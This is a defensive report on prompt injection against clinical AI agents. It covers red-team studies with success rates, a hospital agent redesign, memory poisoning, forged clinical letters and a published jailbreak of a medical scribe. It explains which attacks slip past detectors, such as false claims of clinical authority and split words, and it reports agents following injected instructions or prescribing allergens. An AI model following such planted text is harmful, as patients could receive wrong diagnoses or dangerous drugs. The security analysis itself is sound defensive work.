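If each attack has probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 attempts without a success, the limit is about 7%, so a supplier that reports "0% attack success" from such a test has not ruled out that one attack in fourteen works. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. CaMeL had no successful attacks in 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini, which gives a limit of about 0.8%.

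As with the browser tests of Opus 5, these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Narisetty and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points for their average adaptive result across three runs. All three runs used the same cases, though, and different cases could have given a quite different result. On the Slack tasks, the gap between the standard and adaptive attacks was fewer than three cases per run.

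The 54.2% success rate against PIGuard comes from only 13 of 24 cases, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 72%. The conclusion that vague requests are riskier is plausible, but a larger sample could easily change the exact figure.

A low attack success rate may have little to do with the defence. The fixed attacks in AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective. The rate may also be low because the agent has stopped working. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%.

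### What a useful test report contains

A clinic that is choosing a supplier, or paying for its own test, should ask for:

- the exact versions of the model and defence, with the policy and the list of tools
- what the attacker knew and could see, how many revisions the test allowed, and whether people attacked the system as well as software
- the number of different cases and the number of successes, with an interval
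- the share of scenarios that anyone broke, as well as the share of attempts that worked
- results for the same attacks with the defence switched off
- the share of ordinary work completed with and without the defence, and how often staff had to approve something
- what the testers counted as a successful attack

How a benchmark sets up attacks and counts successes can greatly change the result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the Agent Security Bench benchmark gave agents attacker-controlled tools even when the agents had not selected them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. For the clinic assistant, the report should count leaked data, unauthorised actions and altered clinical content separately, because a defence may prevent the first two but not the third.

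### Would anyone go to this trouble to attack a clinic?

Few people who want to harm a clinic have the skill or time of the researchers who broke these defences. The researchers' search also received the detectors' confidence scores, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who posts a letter to a clinic sees none of this. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

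But a commercial language model can now supply much of the skill an attacker needs. The attacker in AutoDojo used only such a model and a count of successes. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it reached a 26% success rate after two rounds of revision, and replacing the attacking model with a different one made little difference. PIGuard is also public, so an attacker can practise on a copy of the filter as well as on a copy of the model.

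The objection is stronger when the underlying model is hard to manipulate. The same cheap attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. A casual attacker would probably give up on a clinic using such a model, but a determined one could spend more or look for a scenario where the model is easier to manipulate.

How much an attacker can learn from each attempt depends partly on how the clinic responds. If a suspicious letter were returned, the sender would know to reword it. The clinic assistant flags such letters for staff instead, so the sender doesn't find out what the filter caught. An attacker who receives an appointment confirmation still learns that the attempt worked, and the assistant can't hide confirmations because honest patients need them.

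## How well did a full set of controls work in a clinical application?

In one hospital application, a full set of controls stopped nearly every attempt to steal data or misuse tools, but attackers who could write in a patient's notes falsified the diagnosis about as often as before. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked the application 500 times, 300 in its original design and 200 after rebuilding it. The study tested several controls together against attacks with clinical goals, whereas most of the tests described so far measured one defence on office or banking tasks.

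### The original design and the redesign

The application writes PDF reports on hospital stays, with a longer template for Covid-19 cases, and suggests a treatment if the doctor has not entered one. The patient records were synthetic, and the chest X-rays came from a public research collection.

In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application built each prompt from copies of records held in the user's browser, where the database's access rules no longer applied. A signed-in user could read and change those copies with an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the server. The agent also used one conversation for all users, so an injection in one user's request could expose another patient's report.

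The redesign builds prompts on the server and divides the work between four agents:

- A router decides which agents and tools a report needs, without access to patient data.
- A patient search agent fetches the record and passes on only the fields that the other agents need.
- An X-ray agent looks up similar X-rays with known diagnoses and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that detects Covid-19. It has no access to details such as the patient's age.
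- A document agent writes the report.

Each agent answers a single call and keeps no conversation history. Each has its own list of permitted tools, and ordinary code enforces the list by blocking and logging any other tool call. An injection detector screens the report request and the record's text fields before any model reads them. A final check looks for unauthorised tool calls before an agent's output is passed on.

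### Three attackers

The first attacker is a signed-in user who alters requests on their way to the server. The second can write in the free-text fields of a patient's record, perhaps through a hijacked staff account or another hospital system. The third can add text to the X-ray collection that the agent searches. For the clinic assistant, the second attacker most resembles someone who sends a referral letter, because the model reads the attacker's text as part of the case.

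Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each attacker and ran each once on five small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack succeeded if it moved the output in the direction the attacker intended.

| Route | Attempts per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered requests | 100 | 59% | not tested |
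| Text in data fields | 100 | 42% | 25% |
| Poisoned retrieval | 100 | 31% | 10% |

Kearns did not run the altered requests against the redesign because the browser no longer supplies any of the prompt. In the original design, replacing one hospital stay's number with another's had worked almost every time. This was an ordinary web security flaw that a better model would not have fixed.

The two other improvements are probably real, but the 100 attempts in each row are not independent, because they repeat the same 20 scenarios on five models. Kearns therefore also compared the designs scenario by scenario. Of the 20 retrieval scenarios, 13 worked on fewer models after the redesign and one worked on more. For data fields, 10 scenarios worked on fewer models and two worked on more, which is weaker evidence.

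No model resisted all three attack routes in the original design. After the redesign, attacks through data fields still succeeded at rates ranging from 15% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 35% on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Stolen records and false diagnoses

Sorting the data-field and retrieval attacks by their goal gives a much clearer picture.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
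|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose data or hidden context | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieval | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through data fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The first three goals lie outside the task of writing a report. Across all three, attackers succeeded 26 times (21.7% of attempts) against the original design and 3 times (2.5%) against the redesign. They obtained patient records seven times from the original design and never from the redesign. The three disclosures from the redesign revealed the system prompt, the list of tools or details of the processing.

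Attacks on the diagnosis through data fields succeeded 23 times out of 30 before the redesign and 22 times after it. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign by any route, 32 changed the Covid-19 finding or its stated probability. All 32 were attacks within the task, because the document agent's job is to report a diagnosis.

The overall rate for data fields does not show this. It fell from 42% to 25%, or 17 fewer successes, but attacks with other goals accounted for 16 of the 17. Only 6 of the 20 data-field scenarios targeted the diagnosis. If all 20 had done so with similar success, the rate would have stayed above 70%. A supplier could make the same product look much safer by testing more attempts to steal data and fewer attempts to change a diagnosis.

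The redesign did reduce successful attacks when the false diagnosis came through retrieval, from 24 to 10 out of 50. Kearns suggests this is because retrieved text now reaches the document agent only through the X-ray agent's structured output, while the doctor's notes reach it directly. This fits the idea of limiting what a quarantined model can return. However, Kearns did not log how each agent handled the retrieved text, so the explanation is untested.

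The most persistent attacks relied on false claims of clinical authority. One retrieved note, which claimed that radiology had overridden the result and included an invented ticket number, still worked on four of the five models after the redesign. Two fake physician's notes requesting a particular Covid-19 probability worked on every model before and after the redesign.

### Which controls stopped the attacks?

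The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the original. Kearns can trace at most 12 of them to a particular control.

In six of the attempts, the model followed the injected instructions and tried to call the tool, but the tool lists, enforced by code outside the model, blocked the call. This is direct evidence for treating the model as untrusted, because the control worked after the model had failed.

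The injection detector accounts for at most another six, all from two scenarios that it rejected outright. The models might have resisted some of those attacks anyway. Its score for a piece of text is

risk = min(1, 0.65S + 0.35A + L)

S is the text's similarity to the closest of 55 known injection phrases. A measures how far the text is from ordinary examples, and L adds up to 0.6 for suspicious keywords. The detector rejects text that scores 0.70 or more. It logs anything from 0.40 up to 0.70 as suspicious but lets it through.

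These weights make a false doctor's note hard to catch. Text at the typical distance from the ordinary examples has an A of about one third. When such text contains none of the keywords, the detector rejects it only if its similarity to a known phrase reaches about 0.90. Both false doctor's notes passed, as did both attacks that split words to disguise them. The detector also never screened retrieved text. However, it rejected none of the legitimate requests in the accuracy tests.

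The other 31 attacks could have failed because of building prompts on the server, dividing the data, the final output check or chance differences in how the models responded. Kearns tested all the controls together, and the output check kept no log of its decisions, so a clinic cannot use these results to decide which controls it could leave out. Kearns proposes testing a single agent with the same protections, which would show how much the division into four agents adds.

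Five attacks worked only against the redesign, and four of those targeted the diagnosis. Each scenario was run only once, so this may just be random variation. Or one agent may have passed false information to another, which then relied on it.

### Accuracy, cost and delay

Kearns also generated 800 reports without any attack, 400 with each design. A report counted as accurate if the application called the right tools, filled in every mandatory field, invented nothing and gave the Covid-19 results correctly. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, and it rose for every model on both types of report.

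That is unusual, since most of the split designs tested on AgentDojo completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. The original design crashed in 24 of its 400 runs and the redesign in 7, but this explains only about 17 of the 56 additional accurate reports. Giving each agent a smaller task may explain much of the rest.

The Covid-19 reports needed more tools and took longer. The times and costs below are medians.

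| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per report | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% → 87.5% | 108 → 127 | 15.2¢ → 17.3¢ |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.0% → 67.5% | 131 → 185 | 1.1¢ → 1.7¢ |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.0% → 80.0% | 170 → 242 | 4.6¢ → 4.9¢ |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.0% → 97.5% | 76 → 89 | 12.5¢ → 12.0¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.5% → 85.0% | 118 → 124 | 9.3¢ → 8.8¢ |

After the redesign, ordinary reports cost 5% to 20% more and took 7 to 22 seconds longer. The extra cost is minor, since a clinic that produced 80 Covid-19 reports a day with Claude Haiku 4.5 would pay about $1.70 more. The delay is acceptable for a report that a doctor reads later, but an extra 72 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini would annoy someone waiting for the report.

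Even after the redesign, 54 of the 400 reports were wrong or missing with nobody attacking the system.

### How far do these results carry over?

The clinic assistant's original design was unusually weak. It had few of the planned controls, and its prompts passed through the user's browser. A clinic that already builds prompts on its server should expect a smaller improvement than Kearns measured.

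Kearns alone redesigned the application, wrote the attacks and the detector's phrase list, and scored the results knowing which design had produced them. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, the company whose platform runs the application, but reports that neither company funded the study. Kearns also sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and calls that analysis exploratory. The 73.3% rate for false diagnoses comes from six scenarios with very little clinical variety, because most of the data-field attacks used the same hospital stay.

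Each model faced only 20 attempts per route, which is too few to rank the models. A measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. The attacks were also fixed rather than adaptive, and larger models might resist more of them. Kearns has not released the attacks publicly, though verified researchers may be able to obtain them to check the results.

### Poisoning what an agent remembers

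Kearns removed conversation history from the agents but did not test attacks on stored memory. Some agents that query records keep past questions and answers and reuse them as examples when answering later questions. If all staff share that memory, one user can plant an entry that misleads another.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that writes code to query hospital records. The attacker was a user with no special access, who asked questions containing a false note that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The attack succeeded if a later, innocent question about the first patient returned the second patient's data. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the false note with one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care.

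| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct entries | up to 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct entries | up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct entries | up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent picked the entries whose wording was closest to the new question. Two of the six correct entries concerned the same patient, and the agent tended to pick them over the poisoned ones. When it retrieved more entries, it picked up poisoned ones again. Planting four false notes instead of two made little difference.

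Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the protection came from earlier correct questions, and the agent may have none about a patient who has just registered.

The study also tested a guard that gave each proposed memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, used as the guard, rejected all 23 proposed entries, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave all 82 a perfect score, but 54 of them were poisoned. The guard failed even though it could compare the agent's answers with the correct ones from the dataset, which a clinic could not do. A second filter at retrieval would have removed none of the 54 because it relied on the same scores.

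General injection detectors have a similar weakness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four of them, including PIGuard and PromptArmor, against memory poisoning. The detectors caught some poisoned entries with obvious injection patterns but could not detect those that looked like legitimate content.

The clinic assistant avoids this attack because it starts a new conversation for each chart and the orchestrator supplies the patient number. If the clinic added shared memory to save time, a planted note could still change how the assistant interpreted the right patient's results.

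### Larger models and other clinical tests

Kearns used small models, but larger ones show much the same pattern. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces for testing agents, including a medical service where agents diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. The user's request was legitimate, but an attacker hid instructions in the agent's environment or tool descriptions. In the medical tests, the attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time on GPT-5.5, 37.5% on GPT-5.4, 49.1% on Gemini 3 Pro, 51.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

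The models ran in different agent software, so these rates reflect the software as well as the models. The researchers also tuned the attacks on GPT-5.1, then replayed successful ones unchanged on the other models.

Attempts to obtain unnecessary personal details were among the least successful. The agent could often be made to choose an expensive drug or test, probably because each choice looked medically reasonable. Chen and colleagues also told the agents, without using any attack technique, to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. The agents complied about 47% of the time on average, but none complied with an equally direct request for unnecessary personal details.

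In Kearns's original design, attackers also changed the diagnosis more often than they obtained data or hidden context (58.8% of attempts versus 12.9%). Part of the gap therefore comes from the models, which already resist requests for private data better than requests for plausible clinical changes. The redesign cut disclosures by two-thirds but false diagnoses by only about a third.

*MPIB* (2026) is a set of 9,697 medical test cases. Across 13 models, moderately harmful answers made up a larger share of the failures when the injection came through retrieved documents than when it was in the user's message. The cases test a model's answers, not a complete application, so they provide little evidence about how well access controls work.

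Checking only the output can also miss a privacy failure. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, placed unique marker strings among the identifiers in 100 synthetic patient records and ran 374,000 trials. They recorded whether agents fetched the identifiers for clinical questions that did not need them, and whether the markers then appeared in the answer.

With no limits in the prompt, three of the five models fetched identifiers unnecessarily in 14% to 97% of trials. The strictest written policy cut this to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In roughly half to nine-tenths of the remaining cases, nothing in the answer showed that the agent had opened the data. Kearns's finding that no patient records were disclosed therefore doesn't prove that the agents read only what they needed.

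The other two models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers unnecessarily, but under one policy it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that a task required. GPT-5.5 stopped making unnecessary lookups under the two strictest policies.

False claims of authority also worked here, although they came from the user rather than from planted text. When the prompt contained a policy, the three weaker models fetched unneeded identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials if the user claimed that somebody had approved the access, compared with about 1% or fewer if the user made a plain request.

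A check before each tool call nearly eliminated the problem in the one model tested. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed calls proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro, it allowed none of 1,356 unnecessary lookups and blocked 0.6% of 3,832 necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but only because it used the same labels that defined the right answers. Lee, Banerjee and Lee consider such a rule sufficient when the task type is available to the application in advance. Kearns's tool lists work similarly, and so would the clinic assistant's booking rules.

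*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes 90 days of securing nine deployed agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's settings file contained 12 access keys. The new design keeps such keys in a separate program, which adds them to approved requests, so the agent never holds them. It also limits which servers each agent can contact. Maiti, an executive in the industry, argues that the design covers eleven attack patterns because each one can be matched to a control. This is weaker evidence than attacking the finished system would provide.

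Researchers could run a test like Kearns's on a standard record system. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a FHIR server with 100 de-identified patients and more than 785,000 records, though its researchers introduce the errors themselves instead of hiding instructions in the records. The server acknowledges changes without saving them. An injection test would need a server that saves them, to check whether a false summary the assistant files in a chart misleads it when it later reopens that chart.

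## What protects the clinical content itself?

Access limits and privilege separation do little against attacks within the task, such as the false diagnoses that persisted after Kearns's redesign, because the model is supposed to let a letter influence its answer. The most reliable protection is to keep facts such as allergies in coded fields that a letter cannot change, and to have ordinary code check every drafted prescription against them. This works only for errors that a rule can describe. For everything else, the clinic depends on a clinician noticing the error, which clinicians in controlled studies often failed to do.

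### A false allergy removal

Suppose Margaret Hughes's chart lists a penicillin allergy. The clinic receives a letter on a hospital allergy clinic's notepaper, reporting that she tested negative for penicillin allergy and asking the GP to remove the allergy from her chart. No such test took place. A week later, Hughes writes through the portal about a chest infection. The assistant reads the letter in her chart and drafts a reply offering her amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

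The assistant has not broken any access rules. It opened only Hughes's chart, the reply would go only to her, and a member of staff still has to send it. An injection detector would find no instruction to the model. The letter is also believable, because most people with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when tested, and allergy clinics write genuine letters like this one.

A hidden line telling the model to leave out the allergy would be a forged instruction, and a doctor who saw it would know something was wrong. The invented test result is a forged fact that could mislead even a doctor who had never used an assistant. It is therefore ordinary falsification of a medical record, and much of the remedy is ordinary record-keeping.

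Language models do make this fraud easier, because official-sounding text sways them, as the invented guidelines did in the thalidomide attacks. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on medical questions, then added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer. The models abandoned 51.5% of their correct answers, and 69.5% when the sentence was presented as a guideline, discharge note or similar authority. High scores on the original questions offered little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% correctly but abandoned 65% of those answers, while GPT-5.4 answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned 36.1%.

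A study using real hospital notes had a similar result. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each discharge summary, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the 20 models accepted false advice more often in discharge notes than in social media conversations.

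### Who wrote the letter, and how it arrived

The record system should label each document with its source, including which account filed it and whether it came by post or over a hospital connection. A model cannot work this out from the text, because a forger can copy the letterhead. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a design for monitoring patients remotely, tags each value on arrival as verified by a device, reported by the patient, taken from the health record or inferred by a model. Inferred values cannot help suppress an alert unless a person confirms them.

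The clinic could apply the same rule to the assistant's summaries, so that a mistaken summary never counts as evidence later. It would need finer tags for the record, where a stranger's letter is stored with the doctor's notes. Hughes's letter would carry the tag "posted, sender unconfirmed", and staff could expose the forgery with one call to the allergy clinic, using the number in their own directory. If the attacker had hijacked the hospital's account, though, the tag would look genuine and probably nobody would ring.

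Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested code that checks whether retrieved results belong to the right patient, come from the authoritative source and have final status. The code also retries failed requests and checks whether uncertain changes went through. When faults occurred, it raised the rate of correct and safe completion by 14 to 47 percentage points on tasks that the agents could do without faults. Removing the checks on retrieved results lowered that rate by 7 to 16 points in three models.

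However, the code did not always make the record safer. In 202 runs per model that required a change to the record, unsafe outcomes fell from 67 to 5 with one model but rose from 125 to 174 with another. The faults tested were accidents, such as mixed-up patients and stale results. A forged letter filed in the right chart with final status would pass the code's checks.

The assistant can also cite the chart entry behind each statement. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a typical answer from an unaided model contained 28 clinical claims with no source to check. The paper's own system, which ran open models on a hospital's hardware, supplied citations for 75% to 80% of claims. Models sometimes invent citations, so the orchestrator should check that each cited document is in Hughes's chart and contains the quoted words. The quotation could still come from a forged letter,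 but the doctor would at least see that this letter is the only support for amoxicillin.

### Checking opinions against findings

Letters contain opinions as well as facts, and a model can compare an opinion with the patient's findings. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) planted false passages in exam cases given to single models and to groups of models that discussed each case. Discussion did not reliably help, because every model in the group read the same false text. The attacks changed 22% to 61% of previously correct answers. A note attributing the wrong answer to a specialist team still worked in 31% to 44% of cases against the best existing defence.

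Yet the models could usually spot the problem when asked directly. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a model had followed the planted passage and asked it to judge that passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. They built a defence on this:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgement.
2. A larger model decides whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
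3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgement against the findings alone.
4. Software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

This cut the success rate to between 4% and 7% and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. Keeping the findings separate was essential, because when the checker could treat the planted text as evidence for itself, the specialist-team note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

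The defence also deleted good advice. A true note raised one system's accuracy from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence in place. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence. The checker keeps only what the model can confirm, whereas GPs refer patients to specialists for opinions they could not have reached themselves. The clinic assistant should therefore mark an unsupported opinion and leave it in place, as it does with suspicious instructions.

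Hughes's letter would probably pass this check, because a negative allergy test is a finding and the request to remove the allergy follows from it. Sakib and colleagues say that their defence does not cover forged findings and that somebody has to check them at the source.

### Rules, and a source that cannot follow instructions

The coded allergy list offers better protection. Ordinary code can apply rules such as these to every draft:

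```
block when drug_class(draft.drug) in active_allergies(current_patient)
block when draft.dose > max_dose(draft.drug, age, kidney_function)
block when interacts(draft.drug, current_drugs(current_patient))
```

The first rule blocks the amoxicillin because the code checks the drug against the coded list and never reads the letter. The model has to put the drug in a separate field, since code could easily miss a phrase like "the same capsules as last spring". An empty allergy list should also block the draft until somebody confirms that the patient has no allergies.

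These rules work only if the coded data is correct. If a receptionist has already removed the allergy because of the letter, the rules will allow the amoxicillin. Removing an allergy therefore needs its own control, such as a clinician's approval after a call to the sender. Some decisions also cannot be checked against a table. For example, no list of drugs or doses can show that a suspected cancer referral should not be "routine".

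The clinic could check general medical claims against a second source that does not generate text. Alber and colleagues, who studied poisoned training data, compared models' output with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives this method's recall as 91.9% and its precision as 81.3%, so it missed about one harmful passage in twelve, and nearly one in five of its warnings was false. Such a database can record that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but it has no information about Hughes.

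### Comparing answers with and without the letter

The orchestrator can run the assistant twice, once with the letter and once without. If the draft written with the letter suggests amoxicillin and the other avoids penicillins, the doctor learns that the dangerous choice depends on that one document. The closest tested method, from Sakib and colleagues, also has the model answer again after removing text, but it removes only passages that have failed a check.

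Genuine letters also change the draft, so staff would soon ignore warnings about every difference between the two runs. The comparison should therefore cover only a short list of items, such as allergies, new drugs and urgency. The second run should leave out every document whose sender nobody has confirmed, because an attacker could send two forged letters that support each other, and removing only one would leave the draft unchanged.

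Giving the model the conflicting evidence also seems to help. In a second test by Zhou and colleagues, the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer and false statements supporting all the others. The models abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers, and the stronger commercial models abandoned fewer than 10%. A real chart rarely states the right answer so plainly, but the orchestrator can at least supply the coded allergy list with every letter.

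### Do clinicians notice wrong output?

All these controls leave a decision to a person. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Goh and colleagues call human approval the "final and most critical layer" for actions such as changing a record.

Some trials support that confidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses, a figure that may leave out errors they missed. Doctors overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the doctors and model together made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from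 other doctors' notes. That suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments, but the comparison did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong.

Studies with planted errors are less reassuring. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

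Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
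| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers of the clinic assistant may do better than this if they check its output, because a doctor can look up an allergy, whereas a mammogram rating is a matter of judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without advice.

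### What helps the reviewer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were seriously wrong. Half the physicians also saw on screen the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light derived from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so either one might account for the gain.

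To work against a forged letter, the traffic light would need to have the other three models rate the draft without being given unconfirmed documents. If they are given the same letter, they may all rate the amoxicillin green, just as the discussing models agreed on planted answers.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats among 101 radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The clinic assistant's approval screen should probably show the allergy entry beside the letter, with the date and author of each, though no trial has tested that layout.

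Careful review also takes time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about 119 seconds per case. At that rate, a doctor with sixty drafts would need about two more hours. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of only about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers a study of 146,000 portal conversations, warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply.

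A clinic can reduce the number of drafts its staff must review by generating fewer. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts, and the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got a reply. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. It is unknown whether doctors would catch more errors if they had fewer drafts to review, because these trials changed the advice or the display, not the workload. A clinic could find out by putting drafts with known errors into a test copy of its system and counting how many of them staff approve in sessions of ten drafts and in sessions of sixty.

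## What has gone wrong in deployed health systems?

Deployed AI tools in healthcare have mostly gone wrong because they had access that somebody should have removed or restricted. Only one of four well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026 involved prompt injection, and that was a security company's test, not a confirmed theft of patient data.

### The Otter recording in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the call and recorded it without notice. It then emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the people on the invitation. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), lists 65 recipients. The transcript included the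 names, diagnoses and treatment of seven inpatients.

The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The organiser had never removed his personal email address from the meeting invitation, though hospital policy did not allow personal addresses there. When he installed Otter in September 2024, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined. He had not attended these meetings himself since leaving, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*.

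The meeting link worked like an access token with no expiry date, and it still opened the meeting 15 months after the physician left. No one attacked the hospital or manipulated a model. Removing departing staff from invitations would have prevented the breach, as would a virtual lobby, where the host admits each participant by hand. The commissioner recommended making lobbies mandatory and auditing how the hospital withdraws access when people leave.

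The hospital's own remedies fit the cause less well. It blocked AI transcription tools on its network and added AI to its privacy training, but the physician no longer worked there and had installed the tool on a personal device. Its new instruction to check the participant list before discussing patients is more useful but depends on a busy doctor remembering it.

The hospital also had trouble getting the data deleted. Of the 65 recipients, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording and got no reply. In October 2025, the commissioner was still telling the hospital to ask Otter itself. The hospital notified the commissioner and the patients 85 days after the meeting, although the email had revealed the breach straight away.

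In the clinic assistant, a member of staff sends every message, which would have stopped the email but not the recording. A threat model also can't cover a tool the analyst doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. It also found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits if hospitals worry about this, so the figures are best treated as a vendor's estimate. Even so, a clinic should ask its staff what they use before it draws the data flow diagram.

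### Heidi Health's scribe

A medical scribe is software that turns a consultation into clinical notes. Health New Zealand, the public health service, gave more than 1,250 emergency department staff access to one made by the Australian company Heidi Health. The scribe's standing instructions told the model never to suggest a diagnosis or treatment of its own.

In February 2026, the security testing company Mindgard got the model to abandon those instructions. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, published on 18 March, reports that the model disclosed its hidden instructions, gave a diagnosis for an invented patient and produced dangerous material unrelated to medicine. The testers typed their prompts into their own accounts, so this was direct injection. They used no real patient records or live consultations.

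Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, called the report "an overclaim". Welsh argues in Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that users had to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the result, as they could with any general chatbot. Welsh calls this a known property of language models, not a vulnerability in the product. Heidi also said it had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard made contact on 19 February. Mindgard's tests had worked on 3 February, and its retest confirmed the fix by 1 March, so both accounts could be true.

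Welsh is right about the immediate harm, since a clinician who tricks a scribe into giving a diagnosis gains nothing that a public chatbot would not provide. Mindgard replies that clinicians may trust the scribe's answer more because their employer approved the tool, and that a tired doctor already has the patient's details open in it. This is plausible, but Mindgard did not test it on clinicians, and the company sells the kind of testing it recommends.

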